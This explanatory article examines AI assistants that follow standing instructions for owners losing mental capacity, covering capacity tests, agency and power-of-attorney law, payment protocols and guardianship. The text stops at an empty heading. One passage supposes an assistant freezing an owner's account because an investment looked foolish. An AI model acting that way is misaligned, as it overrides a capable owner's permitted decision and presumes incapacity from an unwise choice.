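# AI agents acting for people with dementia or declining mental capacity

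## Mental capacity and assistants that act on standing instructions

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to take actions for a person, such as paying, ordering, writing messages or investing. That person is its owner, called the principal in the law of agency. Much of an assistant's work follows from standing instructions, which are orders it keeps carrying out until the owner changes or revokes them. Dementia and some other conditions can take away an owner's mental capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, while the assistant keeps following the instructions. The loss is usually gradual and can go on for a long time before anyone, including the owner, notices.

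### The test of capacity

In England and Wales, mental capacity depends on the decision and when it is made. Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" if, at the relevant time, they cannot make that decision for themselves because of an impairment or disturbance in the functioning of their mind or brain. The same woman may therefore be able to decide on a £50 birthday present but not whether to move her pension into a new fund. She may also be able to make a decision in the morning that she cannot make in the evening.

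Section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists four abilities needed to make a decision, and a person who lacks any one of them is unable to make it. An owner might want her assistant to send £200 to her nephew on the first of every month.

- She must understand the relevant information: that the money is a gift, that it leaves her account monthly, and that it goes on leaving until she stops it. If she can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures, she passes.
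- She must retain that information, though holding it only briefly does not disqualify her.
- She must use or weigh it in reaching the decision, for instance by setting the gift against her rent. Someone can repeat all the facts correctly and still fail at this point.
- She must communicate the decision, by speech, sign language or any other means.

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, and of not deciding at all. A standing instruction is therefore a bigger decision than it looks. A single gift of £200 is small, but repeated every month for six years it comes to £14,400.

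The opening principles of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presume that a person has capacity. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed, and an unwise decision, age, appearance or a medical condition is not by itself proof of incapacity. If the question reaches a court, it is decided on the balance of probabilities, meaning whichever answer is more likely. A retired engineer who puts a tenth of his savings into a friend's failing restaurant may be generous, or wrong, without lacking capacity. An assistant that froze his account because the investment looked foolish would be presuming incapacity from an unwise decision.

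Under the rule on memory, an owner who understands, weighs and approves a monthly payment on Tuesday can have capacity for that decision even if she has forgotten it by Friday. She gave the instruction properly, but she cannot supervise it because she no longer knows it exists. Since the legal test concerns the moment of decision and supervision requires remembering the instruction for months, an owner could lose control of an assistant well before she loses the capacity to instruct it.

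### Ageing, mild cognitive impairment and dementia

Most people become somewhat slower at recalling names or learning new software as they age, but they continue to manage their own affairs. Mild cognitive impairment is a greater decline in memory or thinking than age would explain, though people with it remain largely independent in everyday life. Some later develop dementia, while others stay stable or improve.

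In dementia, cognitive decline interferes with daily life. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026), many diseases can cause it, with Alzheimer's disease contributing to 60–70% of cases. It gets worse over time, but it is not an inevitable part of ageing. Early signs include forgetfulness, losing track of time, and trouble solving problems or making decisions. Changes in mood and behaviour sometimes come before any memory problem. This complicates matters for an assistant with access to a bank account, because the owner's spending might change while her conversation still seems sharp.

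People with dementia also have better and worse hours, and in dementia with Lewy bodies (abnormal protein deposits inside nerve cells) attention can fluctuate widely. Delirium is a separate condition, a state of confusion that develops over hours or days, often after an infection, an operation or a change of medicine. It can affect people who don't have dementia, and it usually clears once doctors treat the cause, though recovery may take weeks and is not always complete. An owner who can't judge an investment while in hospital in March might be able to by May. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* covers temporary as well as permanent impairment, and anyone deciding what is in the best interests of a person who lacks capacity must consider whether that person is likely to regain it, and when.

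An owner may also be unable to perceive his own impairment, a condition clinicians call anosognosia. The illness affects the faculty that would detect it, so he may sincerely say that he checks his statements every week when he does not. This differs from denial, in which a person knows of the problem and pushes it away. Anosognosia varies a good deal between people and between tasks, and a safeguard that relies on the owner to report trouble will help people who have it least.

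Many people have dementia, though the available figures do not directly measure how many lack mental capacity. WHO counts 57 million people living with dementia in 2021, over 60% of them in low- and middle-income countries, and nearly 10 million new cases a year. Alzheimer's Disease International's *Dementia facts & figures* projects 139 million by 2050. For the United States, the Alzheimer's Association (2026) estimates that 7.4 million people have clinical Alzheimer's dementia, which excludes other dementias. The charity BrightFocus reports in *Alzheimer's Disease* that almost 10% of Americans aged 65 and older have dementia and another 22% have mild cognitive impairment, together nearly a third of the age group.

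These figures do not measure how many people lack capacity. Many people with mild dementia can still make many of their own decisions, and the totals exclude people who have only delirium. Diagnosis is also a poor guide, since Alzheimer's Disease International reports that up to three quarters of people with dementia worldwide have never been diagnosed. An assistant that took extra care only after a diagnosis could therefore miss most of the owners concerned. Taking extra care with every owner from age 65 would insult many competent people and still miss young-onset cases, which WHO says account for up to 9% of dementia cases.

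### What assistants can do with money and messages

In 2026, companies released many consumer assistants that work unattended. OpenAI launched its version, called dots, on 29 September. Each dot runs continuously on its own cloud computer and can connect to over 4,000 apps, as Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents* (2026). The owner writes rules for which actions the dot may take alone, which need approval, and which it may never take. When it has no task, it does background research through read-only connections, so it cannot send messages or change anything unasked. In an OpenAI example cited by Digital Trends, a dot finds an unsent invoice and prepares it for the owner's approval.

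Meta's assistant, Muse, books travel and manages email. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quotes an analyst who considered Muse very much a consumer product and dots more suited to professionals. Individual plans that include dots start at $100 a month, which also suggests that they are better suited to professionals.

Assistants can also see much of their owners' finances. If an owner links her accounts, OpenAI's ChatGPT can show her a dashboard of her spending, subscriptions, upcoming payments and investments. It can also save details she mentions, such as a savings goal or a debt to her parents, as "Financial memories" for later conversations. These records could become useful evidence of what she wanted while she was well. But they could also become outdated, and an owner who has forgotten the debt would be unable to correct the entry.

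Companies have introduced payments more cautiously. Visa (2026) announced in June that it would supply its network for purchases through OpenAI's products. It expected most purchases to need a person's approval at first, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), and the launch roughly matched that expectation. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, announced that dots could make payments for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, with a security check for every purchase. The owner sees the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a fingerprint or a face scan, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. The payment network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the assistant nor the shop receives the real one.

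A fingerprint is good evidence of who approved a purchase but no evidence that the person understood it. Someone with dementia can still approve a purchase with her fingerprint when she no longer understands what she is buying.

OpenAI also expects owners to approve whole classes of purchases in advance, within limits on amount, category or time period. Those controls are planned and did not form part of the first release, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet* makes clear. The plumbing for them exists on paper, however. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an open specification for payments by AI agents, has a mode called "Human Not Present", which works like this:

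1. The assistant drafts a set of constraints on what it may buy and pay.
2. The owner approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary deterministic code with no language model behind it.
3. The approved constraints become an open mandate, a signed digital authorisation tied to that assistant's cryptographic key.
4. Later, with the owner away, the assistant finds a purchase and signs for it with its own key.
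5. The merchant and the payment side check the signatures, and check the purchase against the constraints, before any money moves.

Two details of the protocol happen to suit a forgetful owner. It recommends the shortest expiry date that still lets the assistant finish its task, and its rules are meant to stop an assistant from approving several different purchases with one open mandate. On that reading, a monthly order would need fresh approval each month, which limits how long the assistant can act on an old instruction. But the specification checks only signatures, constraints and matching records, so a purchase would still pass if the owner lost capacity between steps 2 and 4.

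Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, says that payments are moving from events that a user triggers to continuous processes that follow a policy, but that current infrastructure assumes a human at the checkout. The shift is at an early stage. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet* reports over 10 million users for Muse, while DoorDash and Uber report relatively few orders from AI agents. These figures are not broken down by age and cannot be used to estimate how many users already have dementia.

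### Where the owner's control comes from

A standing instruction consists of access to an account, a trigger (a date, a price, an incoming letter), an action, some limits and a way of ending. An owner might tell her assistant, "Renew my insurance every spring, pay any bill from the care agency, and keep my savings in the fund we chose." The appeal is that she gives the order once, and each trigger then sets off its action without another decision from her.

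Her control over the arrangement now depends on her stepping in when something goes wrong. If the care agency starts billing for visits nobody made, she has to notice, then judge whether the charge is an error or a new rate and whether the old instruction should still cover it. To revoke or change the instruction, she has to remember that it exists, find the setting or the words, and follow through if the assistant asks her a question. Dementia can damage any of the abilities these steps require. Noticing draws mostly on memory and attention, judging on understanding and weighing information, and revoking on all of these plus communication.

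A standing instruction continues without any action from the owner, but stopping it requires nearly every ability that the illness erodes. An ordinary bank standing order has the same flaw, though it only sends a fixed sum to a fixed account. An assistant interprets its instruction each time it acts, deciding which letters count as bills and which offers count as renewals, so it may apply an old instruction in circumstances the owner never considered.

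Asking for approval every time does not fully solve this. An owner who no longer understands the requests may approve them all or ignore them. If she ignores them, the insurance lapses and the care agency stops coming, which can hurt her as much as a wrong payment would.

### Four situations and two kinds of doubt

An owner's capacity to make a given decision may be intact, uncertain, lost or regained. In any of these states, the assistant may have to decide whether to keep following an old instruction or whether to obey a new one, and these two decisions require different evidence.

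| Capacity for the decision | An instruction from the past | An instruction given now |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | May no longer fit the facts, but the owner can say so | Is the owner's own decision, even if unwise |
| Uncertain | May have slipped the owner's mind | May be a real choice, a symptom, or somebody else's idea |
| Lost | Records what the owner once wanted; she can no longer update it | Expresses a present wish without a capable decision behind it |
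| Regained | Is again hers to confirm or cancel | Is a capable decision, and may aim to undo what happened in between |

An old instruction may be unreliable because the owner lacked capacity when she gave it, or because she might not want it now that her needs, her money or the people around her have changed. A payment she set up eight months ago may date from a time when her judgement was already failing, so an early date alone does not make it sound. The instruction may also be in legal doubt, because loss of capacity can end an agent's authority unless something like a durable power of attorney (a written grant of authority that survives the loss) preserves it.

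The assistant has fresher evidence about a new instruction, since it can ask the owner what she means and explain the consequences in simpler terms. Revocation is the hard case because it is a new instruction about an old one. Suppose the owner, now often confused, tells her assistant to cancel the care agency. Obeying may undo an arrangement she made carefully while she was well. But if the assistant refuses, she loses the power to stop it when outside checks on it may be weakest, and she may have a good reason to cancel, such as a carer who steals.

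The same owner can also be in several rows of the table at once, because capacity is specific to each decision. She may be able to decide to cancel a magazine, have doubtful capacity to decide about the care agency, and be unable to assess the fund. A single "capable" or "incapable" setting in the assistant would be wrong for at least one of these decisions, and the care agency's next bill will fall due even if nobody has settled whether she can decide about it.

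## What statutes and case law say about agents and powers of attorney

Long before software could pay bills, courts had to decide what happens when an agent keeps acting after the principal loses capacity. The agents in the old cases are wives, sons and solicitors, and the dispute is usually over who bears the resulting loss. Much depends on the difference between actual authority, which the principal has given, and apparent authority, which an outsider may reasonably believe in because of something the principal said or did.

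Higgins, in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, gives an example of how an agent can bind someone after losing the authority to act for them. A collector asks a friend to bid up to £75 for an antique table at an auction in Hobart and writes to tell the auctioneers. The day before the sale, he tells the friend not to bid but doesn't tell the auctioneers. The friend buys the table anyway, for £40. The collector must pay because the auctioneers could still rely on his letter. Someone who tells her AI assistant to call off a purchase could be in the same position if the assistant buys the item anyway and the shop hasn't been told.

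### The Restatement's rules on lost capacity

The usual American starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, though it does not bind them. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and "subject to the principal's control". *Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency* (Meiklejohn, 1986) explains that, in traditional theory, this requirement of control means the principal must be able to understand what the agent does and approve or disapprove of it. On that theory, an agent whose principal has lost that ability should have no authority.

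Section 3.04 of the Restatement likewise says that an individual can act as principal only if she would have capacity to do the act herself at the time the agent does it. For the owner who sends her nephew £200 a month, this test applies on each payment date, so having had capacity when she set up the payment is not enough.

On its own, that rule would cast doubt on every payment an agent made while the principal temporarily lacked capacity. Under Section 3.08, however, loss of capacity to do an act ends the agent's actual authority to do that act only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. An agent therefore keeps his authority when the principal has delirium, which will probably pass, or when he merely suspects that the principal's memory is failing. With dementia, the loss may well be permanent, but it rarely has a clear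 starting date, and most families never ask a court for a ruling. Section 3.08 protects agents and outsiders throughout this uncertain period, which can last years, but gives the principal very little protection.

Section 3.09(2) may be more useful to her. Under it, authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action, and nobody has to prove incapacity. If an owner has told her agent to pay every bill from the care agency, and the police then charge the agency's manager with billing for visits that never happened, a sensible agent stops paying whether or not the owner can follow the news. But the agent has to guess her wishes, and one who guesses too freely will stop payments she still wants.

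Under section 3.10, a principal can revoke the agent's authority despite any earlier agreement between them, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. The rule contains no test of the principal's mental state. Section 8.09 requires the agent to comply with all her lawful instructions. An agent who read only these two rules would stop as soon as a confused principal told him to, although someone could later dispute whether she was capable of revoking his authority. Under section 3.11, the agent's apparent authority can continue after his actual authority ends, until outsiders no longer have reason to believe he is authorized, so someone also has to tell the bank and the shops about the revocation.

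### Drew v Nunn, Yonge v Toynbee and Blankley

In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband led a tradesman to believe that his wife could buy on his credit. He then fell ill, assigned her his income, and became insane. While he was in a mental home, she ordered boots and shoes and did not pay for them. After he recovered, the tradesman sued him, and the Court of Appeal made him pay.

Higgins shows that the three judges agreed on little else. Brett thought the husband's insanity had ended the wife's authority, but that when one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should fall on the one whose representation caused it. Cotton saw no need to decide whether her authority had ended, because the husband was liable until the tradesman had notice of his condition. Bramwell held that insanity short of "dementia", then a broad term for the loss of one's mental faculties, did not end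 her authority.

In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), Toynbee appointed solicitors when he was facing a defamation claim, but became insane before the claim formally began. Unaware of this, the solicitors filed a defence for him. When the action collapsed, the Court of Appeal ordered them to pay the other side's costs personally. By acting for Toynbee, they had implicitly promised that they had his authority, and their ignorance was no excuse. Under section 3.08 of the American rules, their authority would have lasted until they had notice of his insanity.

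Some textbooks reconcile the two English cases by saying that only the husband in *Drew* had represented his agent to the outside world. Higgins rejects this, and he seems right, because Toynbee had clearly represented his agents as well by writing to the other side's solicitors to say who was acting for him. Higgins instead proposes that the agent can still bind the principal unless the outsider knows of the incapacity, or unless the transaction is one that a person of unsound mind could not carry out in person. Such a person could buy shoes, for example, but could not conduct a lawsuit without a court-appointed representative. CLIC's *Agency*, a public legal guide for Hong Kong, still gives both older cases as the law. According to the guide, incapacity automatically ends an ordinary agent's authority, but the principal may still owe money to an outsider who did not know of the incapacity.

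People who regain capacity may be able to undo some transactions made for them while they lacked it. In *McLaughlin v Daily Telegraph* (1904), a wife sold her husband's shares under a power of attorney that turned out to be void. After he recovered, the High Court of Australia held that the companies had to put him back on their share registers. He agreed to give up any benefit he had received from the sale.

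*Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2015) concerned a woman who lost capacity more than once. She suffered brain damage during surgery in 1999, and her father brought a claim for her in 2002. By May 2005 she had regained capacity, and she hired solicitors on a no-win-no-fee agreement. In February 2007 psychiatrists found that she had lost capacity again, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Loss of capacity does not automatically terminate solicitor's retainer* (2014). The Court of Protection, which handles such matters in England and Wales, then appointed a partner in the same firm of solicitors as her deputy, or guardian of her property.

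The claim settled for £2.6 million plus costs. The solicitors' bill was £372,724, according to the Law Gazette, and the hospital trust objected to paying about £185,000 of it for work done after the appointment. The trust argued that a solicitor is an agent and that an agent's authority ends when the client loses capacity, so the contract had ended too. A costs judge agreed, but Phillips J reversed his decision in the High Court, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reversal.

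According to Mental Health Law Online's headnote to the High Court ruling, the solicitors' contract did not automatically end when their actual authority did, a distinction the trust had not made. The Court of Appeal added that, given the client's history, both sides must have foreseen another spell of incapacity, and that the incapacity caused only "a short period of delay" until a deputy could give instructions.

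An assistant's subscription might survive in the same way, with the owner's contract with the company and the monthly charge continuing while nobody was in a position to direct the assistant. *Blankley* suggests waiting for a proper substitute rather than declaring everything void. But in that case somebody had applied for a deputy, and the Court of Appeal relied partly on a known history of losing and regaining capacity, which an owner in a first, slow decline will not have.

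### The origin of durable powers

The old rule ended an agent's authority when the principal lost capacity, which was when the principal most needed an agent. The alternative was to ask a court to appoint a guardian, a process many people thought humiliating, slow and expensive. American legislatures responded with the durable power of attorney, which either stays in force after the principal loses capacity or takes effect at that point. The drafters of one model code described it as "senility insurance" for people unable or unwilling to put their property into a trust. Meiklejohn reports that nearly all the states had passed such a statute by 1986.

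He also describes *Campbell v United States*, which shows how much could depend on an ordinary, non-durable power. Lionel Campbell was 62 and healthy when he gave his son full authority in 1965. On 9 December 1976 he had a cerebral haemorrhage. The next day his son used the power to buy him a Treasury bond with a face value of $200,000, apparently for about $155,000. The bond paid only 3.5% interest, but the government had promised to accept such bonds at face value in payment of estate tax. Campbell died 23 days after the purchase.

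The government refused to honour the bond at face value, arguing that the son's authority ended when his father lost capacity. The court sided with the estate because no judge had declared Campbell incapable and his condition might still have been reversible on the day of the purchase. The purchase was therefore voidable rather than void, which meant that Campbell or his heirs could cancel it but the government could not. Meiklejohn thinks the family saved about $20,000.

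The case gives only limited support for letting an agent continue to act after the principal loses capacity. The judges did not decide what would have followed if the son had waited long enough for someone to appoint a guardian, and they were judging a purchase that had already happened. Meiklejohn found that when someone asked a court whether an agent should go on acting, the court said no. In *Capital National Bank v Stoll*, for instance, a man of 87 had authorised his son to run his business until the final distribution of his estate. When the father became incapable, a California court upheld an order that kept the son away from the father's property.

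Meiklejohn argues in a footnote that when someone appoints an agent whom nobody can supervise, the law should enforce that choice only if she went through standard formalities. These make her stop and think, and they leave evidence of what she meant. An AI assistant's settings page leaves good evidence, since it records the date and wording of every instruction, but it does little to make the owner stop and think. An owner who taps "always allow" for the care agency's bills is probably thinking about next month, not about being unable to turn the setting off in eight years.

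### How the Uniform Power of Attorney Act works

The main American model today is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). The commissioners are lawyers whom the states appoint to draft model statutes, which each state may adopt and alter. Fourteen jurisdictions had adopted the act by early 2013, according to Whitton, the drafting committee's reporter, in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest* (2013). The act covers property and leaves health-care decisions to other laws. It uses "agent" for the person called the attorney here.

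If an owner signs a power of attorney naming her daughter as attorney, section 104 makes it durable, meaning that it survives the owner's incapacity, unless it expressly says otherwise. The previous model statute had the opposite default, and the commissioners changed it because they believed most people would want the power to survive.

Under section 109, a power of attorney takes effect immediately unless the person granting it chooses a later event. One that takes effect when she becomes incapacitated is called a springing power. She can name someone to decide whether that has happened. If she names no one, or that person cannot or will not decide, a physician or (in states that adopt the optional wording) a licensed psychologist must find in writing that she is incapacitated. The commissioners favour immediate powers because they think anyone she would trust later should be trustworthy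 now. In a survey they cite, 61% of the lawyers who responded said their clients preferred immediate powers and 23% said springing ones, but 89% wanted the law to permit springing powers.

Under section 110, the power lasts until an event such as death, revocation or a stated end date, however many years have passed since she signed it. The AP2 payment protocol, by contrast, favours short expiry dates. If the attorney is her husband, his authority ends when either of them files for divorce, unless the document provides otherwise. Revocation or any other termination has no effect on someone who acts in good faith without actually knowing of it.

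Section 114 imposes duties on the daughter in place of her mother's supervision. She must follow her mother's reasonable expectations as far as she actually knows them, and otherwise act in her mother's best interest. She must act in good faith and stay within the authority granted. The document cannot remove any of these duties. She must also be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair her impartiality, take ordinary care, keep records, and try to preserve the estate plan if that is in her mother's interest. Her mother can change this second set of duties in the document.

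Some acts need an express grant under section 201, because they could drain the owner's property or change who inherits it:

- making a gift;
- creating, changing or ending a trust during the owner's lifetime;
- changing beneficiaries or rights of survivorship;
- passing the attorney's authority on to somebody else;
- giving up certain pension and survivor benefits.

So a general power to manage the mother's money would not let her daughter send the nephew his monthly £200. The document would have to mention gifts.

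The commissioners required the daughter to show her accounts to only a few parties, including her mother, a guardian, a protective agency and a court. She has 30 days to respond to a request, with a possible extension. But many more people, including relatives, heirs and the mother's caregiver, may ask a court to review what she has done. If the mother can no longer complain, a petition from one of them may be the only way to discover theft by the person holding her power of attorney.

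The commissioners also worried about banks that turn attorneys away. In their survey, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting institutions to accept a power, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. The Act therefore penalises unreasonable refusal and protects a business that accepts a notarised power in good faith, without requiring it to investigate the attorney. As a result, the owner bears the risk if the power turns out to be invalid.

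### Court findings, Florida's rule and the English lasting power

States disagree about how a court's finding of incapacity should affect an existing power of attorney. Under section 108 of the Uniform Act, if a court appoints a guardian for the owner's property, the attorney must answer to the guardian as well but keeps her authority unless the court limits or ends it. This part of the section is optional. The commissioners wanted to respect the owner's choice of attorney and to discourage relatives from seeking guardianship merely to displace the attorney.

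In Florida, by contrast, a finding of total or partial incapacity ends the power of attorney unless the court lets the attorney keep certain authority, under Florida Statutes' *Termination or suspension of power of attorney or agent’s authority* (2023). Starting incapacity proceedings suspends the power. If the attorney is the person's parent, spouse, child or grandchild, it is suspended only if whoever brings the case also files a sworn motion against that attorney. An attorney whose authority is suspended can ask the court for permission to act in an emergency.

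Florida's rule stops a dishonest attorney sooner, but it also lets a hostile relative stop an honest one, and the care agency's bill may go unpaid in the meantime. An AI assistant could not determine who was in charge from "proceedings have begun" alone. It would also need the state, the attorney's relationship to the person they act for, and what else was on the court file.

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* provides for separate lasting powers of attorney for property and for health and welfare. The person making one, called the donor, must have capacity at the time. An independent person must certify that she understands it and is under no pressure, and nobody can use it until the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it. An attorney for property may start acting before the donor loses capacity, unless she has ruled that out. Once she lacks capacity, the attorney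 must act in her best interests, taking account of her past and present wishes. American attorneys under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act follow the person's known expectations first and turn to her best interests when they don't know them. English attorneys may give only reasonable presents on customary occasions such as birthdays, along with some charitable gifts, so a monthly transfer to a nephew would probably need the Court of Protection's approval.

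Parliament passed the *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* to allow people to make and register lasting powers of attorney online as well as on paper, with identity checks. The reform concerns the form of the document and how the Public Guardian processes it, and does not add software to the list of possible attorneys. Identity checks cannot show what the donor understands, so an independent certificate is still needed to confirm her understanding.

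### Who can revoke a power

In England, a person who has granted a lasting power of attorney can revoke it at any time while she has the capacity to do so. Once she loses that capacity, she can no longer revoke it, but the Court of Protection can remove an attorney who misbehaves. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act appears to imply a similar limit. Its section on termination lists revocation by the principal without any mental test. Under section 116, however, a court must dismiss a petition to review the attorney's conduct if the principal asks it to, unless she "lacks capacity to revoke" the attorney's authority. That exception would make little sense if a person without capacity could revoke. The Act does not separately define this capacity, so courts have to work out what the principal needs to understand.

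Under section 166.042 of the Texas Health and Safety Code, a person may revoke a medical directive at any time, whatever their mental state or competency. Such a directive records the person's wishes about life-sustaining treatment. Section 166.155 sets the same rule for a medical power of attorney.

A likely reason for the Texas rule on directives is that many directives refuse treatment. If a confused patient revokes such a refusal, doctors tend to keep treating her, which keeps her alive while others work out what she wants. Financial decisions have no equally safe default, since cancelling the care agency could either protect the owner or harm her.

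Requiring a person to have capacity before she can revoke a power of attorney protects her from a stranger who persuades her to dismiss her daughter as attorney. It also leaves her with a bad attorney until someone else acts. That is tolerable because the attorney owes her duties, keeps records and can be taken to court. An AI assistant has no legal duties of its own, so the argument for overriding a confused person's "stop" is much weaker for software than for a human attorney, at least when someone can quickly restore a payment she turns out to need.

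### Whether software can hold a power

An AI assistant cannot hold a power of attorney under the Uniform Act. Section 102 defines an agent as a "person", and a person as an individual, a corporation, a trust, a government body or some other legal or commercial entity. A computer program is none of these. The Restatement's definition of agency also requires two persons, and its official commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In England, an attorney must be an adult or, if the power covers only property, a trust corporation.

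The company that runs the assistant, however, is a legal person. Under the Uniform Act, a power of attorney is any record that grants authority to act in the principal's place, "whether or not the term power of attorney is used". Both the record and the signature can be electronic, and someone can accept an appointment by starting to do the work. An owner who signs on screen to authorise the company to pay her bills might therefore have made it her attorney. If so, the power would be durable by default, and the company would owe her loyalty and care and have to keep records.

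A court could easily decide that signing up for a payment tool does not create a power of attorney. The commissioners' comments confine the definition to grants that appear on their face to be powers of attorney, and a customer who sets up the tool has not obviously appointed the firm that sold it. She has probably bought a service. But the wording of the sign-up screen would matter, and a company that advertised its assistant as acting "in your place" would strengthen the argument that the agreement is a power of attorney. That argument would fail in England, where an agreement must be registered to be a lasting power of attorney.

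A human attorney managing her mother's affairs may also want to use an AI assistant. Section 201 requires an express grant before she can delegate her authority, but delegation in the Act means giving it to another person. Letting software pay the gas bill looks more like using a calculator or a bank's direct debit, so she carries full responsibility. An attorney who carefully chooses and monitors a human delegate is not liable for that delegate's errors, but nothing in the section extends that protection to a program's errors.

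### What becomes of the standing instructions

Suppose the owner, while she was well, told her assistant to pay the care agency and to send her nephew £200 a month. She now has severe dementia, and the assistant is still following both instructions.

The permissions a person gives an AI assistant may lapse when that person loses capacity, if the assistant is treated like an agent and the old English rule applies. The comparison is shaky because the law does not recognise the assistant as an agent. Even if a court accepted it, the result under American law would depend on whether the agent had notice of a permanent loss of capacity or a court finding, and it is unclear whose notice would count. The assistant's records might show the same question asked every morning for six months, though no employee of the company has read them. Under the Uniform Act, a business that accepts a power of attorney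 is judged by what the employee handling the transaction actually knew, but an automated payment has no such employee. If courts applied that approach to assistants, a company could avoid having notice indefinitely by not having anyone read the records.

Treating the assistant as a tool fits the present law better. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which nearly every American state has enacted, provides that automated systems can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. Each payment the assistant makes is then the owner's own act, and older contract law determines whether she can undo it. In *Imperial Loan Co v Stone* (1892), as Higgins explains, the English Court of Appeal held that an insane person could avoid a contract only by proving both the incapacity and the other side's knowledge of it. A care agency whose staff see her every day might well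 know of her incapacity, but an online shop would not, so it could keep her money.

On this reading the instructions continue, so the assistant would keep sending the nephew £200 unless told to stop. The daughter could not make the same payment without an express power to make gifts, even though she owes duties and can be taken to court, while the assistant owes none. Treating software as a mere tool therefore gives it more freedom in practice than the law gives a trusted human.

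Control can also pass to the attorney. If the owner granted her daughter a durable power over her banking, the daughter acts in her place and can change or cancel what the assistant does. This is the best outcome, because a capable person again supervises the tool, and the law already defines that person's duties to the owner. But the daughter has to know that the instructions exist, and the assistant has to recognise her authority, or both may pay the same bill. The commissioners warn of inconsistent actions when an owner appoints two human attorneys who can each act alone. An attorney working alongside an unsupervised assistant runs a similar risk.

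The assistant's records could be valuable to her, because she must follow her mother's expectations only as far as she actually knows them. Whitton illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary client, Douglas, who appoints his wife as attorney and his 26-year-old son as her successor. Douglas and his wife have helped their three children unequally, with a deposit for a house, law school fees and legal bills after a drink-driving charge, and they even things out by changing who inherits what. His wife knows this, but Douglas wants to keep it from his son. If the wife dies and the son takes over, he will not know what his father expects.

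The son might learn everything he needs from a log of Douglas's conversations with an assistant, but he might also learn what his father wanted to keep private. Whitton also warns that written expectations may be "frozen in time", leaving the attorney unable to respond when circumstances change. A standing instruction is an extreme case because the software will apply it literally. If someone has shown the daughter the instruction, she can treat the £200 as evidence of her mother's affection for the nephew and still conclude that her mother would not want it paid once the care bills exceed her income.

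### Incapacity "even with the use of technological assistance"

Under the Uniform Act, a person is incapacitated if she cannot manage her property or business affairs because of an impairment in her ability to take in and evaluate information, or to make or communicate decisions, "even with the use of technological assistance". AI assistants may make that last phrase much more important. It easily covers a hearing aid or a speech device, but it was in the Act in 2006, long before a program could explain a bank statement in conversation.

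For example, a woman may no longer be able to follow her bank statement alone. Her assistant reads it to her and points out that the care agency has charged £60 more than last month. She remembers that the carer stayed late twice, and decides to pay. She has evaluated the information and made a decision with help, so she is not incapacitated on this matter, and a springing power of attorney should not take effect.

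Her neighbour's assistant also keeps every bill paid, but the neighbour approves whatever appears on the screen and cannot explain any of it. The sensible reading is that he is incapacitated, because the definition concerns the individual's abilities and the software is making his decisions. But because his affairs look in order, his family never sees the unpaid bills and angry letters that might have sent them to a doctor. If he made a springing power, it may not take effect until years after he needed it, while an immediate power would let his attorney check on things without waiting for a medical finding.

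A doctor who examines either of them has to decide whether to leave the assistant switched on. The woman may fail a test she is entitled to pass if it is off, but leaving it on may hide the neighbour's failure unless the doctor asks him to explain in his own words what he has just approved.

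## Guardianship and supported decision-making: the laws and their results

If a woman loses capacity without having signed a durable power of attorney, her daughter must ask a court for the right to manage her accounts. The court can appoint the daughter or a stranger as guardian, and the usual order removes most of the mother's power to decide for herself. Many disability-rights advocates want to replace such orders with supported decision-making, in which helpers explain and communicate but the person still decides. An AI assistant can already do some of that explaining, though the laws so far have been written only for human helpers.

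### How a court appoints a guardian

Each American state has its own guardianship law, but the procedures are broadly similar. Someone files a petition, the court notifies the person concerned, and a judge hears evidence about what that person can and cannot do. Many states call a guardian of property a conservator, and England calls one a deputy.

Maine bases its guardianship rules on the uniform guardianship act of 2017, a model statute for the states. Under the Maine Legislature's *Basis for appointment of guardian for adult*, a judge who appoints a guardian needs clear and convincing evidence that the person cannot meet essential requirements for health, safety or self-care. That standard is stricter than the English balance of probabilities. The cause must be that the person cannot evaluate information, or make or communicate decisions, even with technological assistance or supported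 decision-making. The judge must also find that no less restrictive arrangement would meet the person's needs.

A squalid house alone does not meet that kind of standard. In February 2024, sheriff's deputies in Michigan found a woman living among many dogs, with faeces on the floor. She told them that some of the dogs had died. The state's health department obtained a guardianship and a conservatorship over her. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2025) vacated both orders because the department had not offered clear and convincing evidence that she was incapacitated.

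The National Center for State Courts' *Establishment of Guardianships*, an older guide, says that a full guardianship takes away all of a person's individual rights and advises judges to use it only as a last resort. The guardian decides where the person lives and who treats them, while a conservator controls their money. If an AI assistant has been paying the person's care agency or sending a nephew a monthly gift, the conservator decides whether those payments continue.

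Under American standards from the Third National Guardianship Summit, a 2011 meeting of professional and advocacy groups, conservators should consider the person's current wishes, past practices, likely choices and best interests. The standards do not rank these factors, so a conservator who stopped the nephew's gift and one who continued it could both claim to have complied. Courts supervise conservators mostly by requiring regular reports and accounts.

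### Limited orders and single decisions

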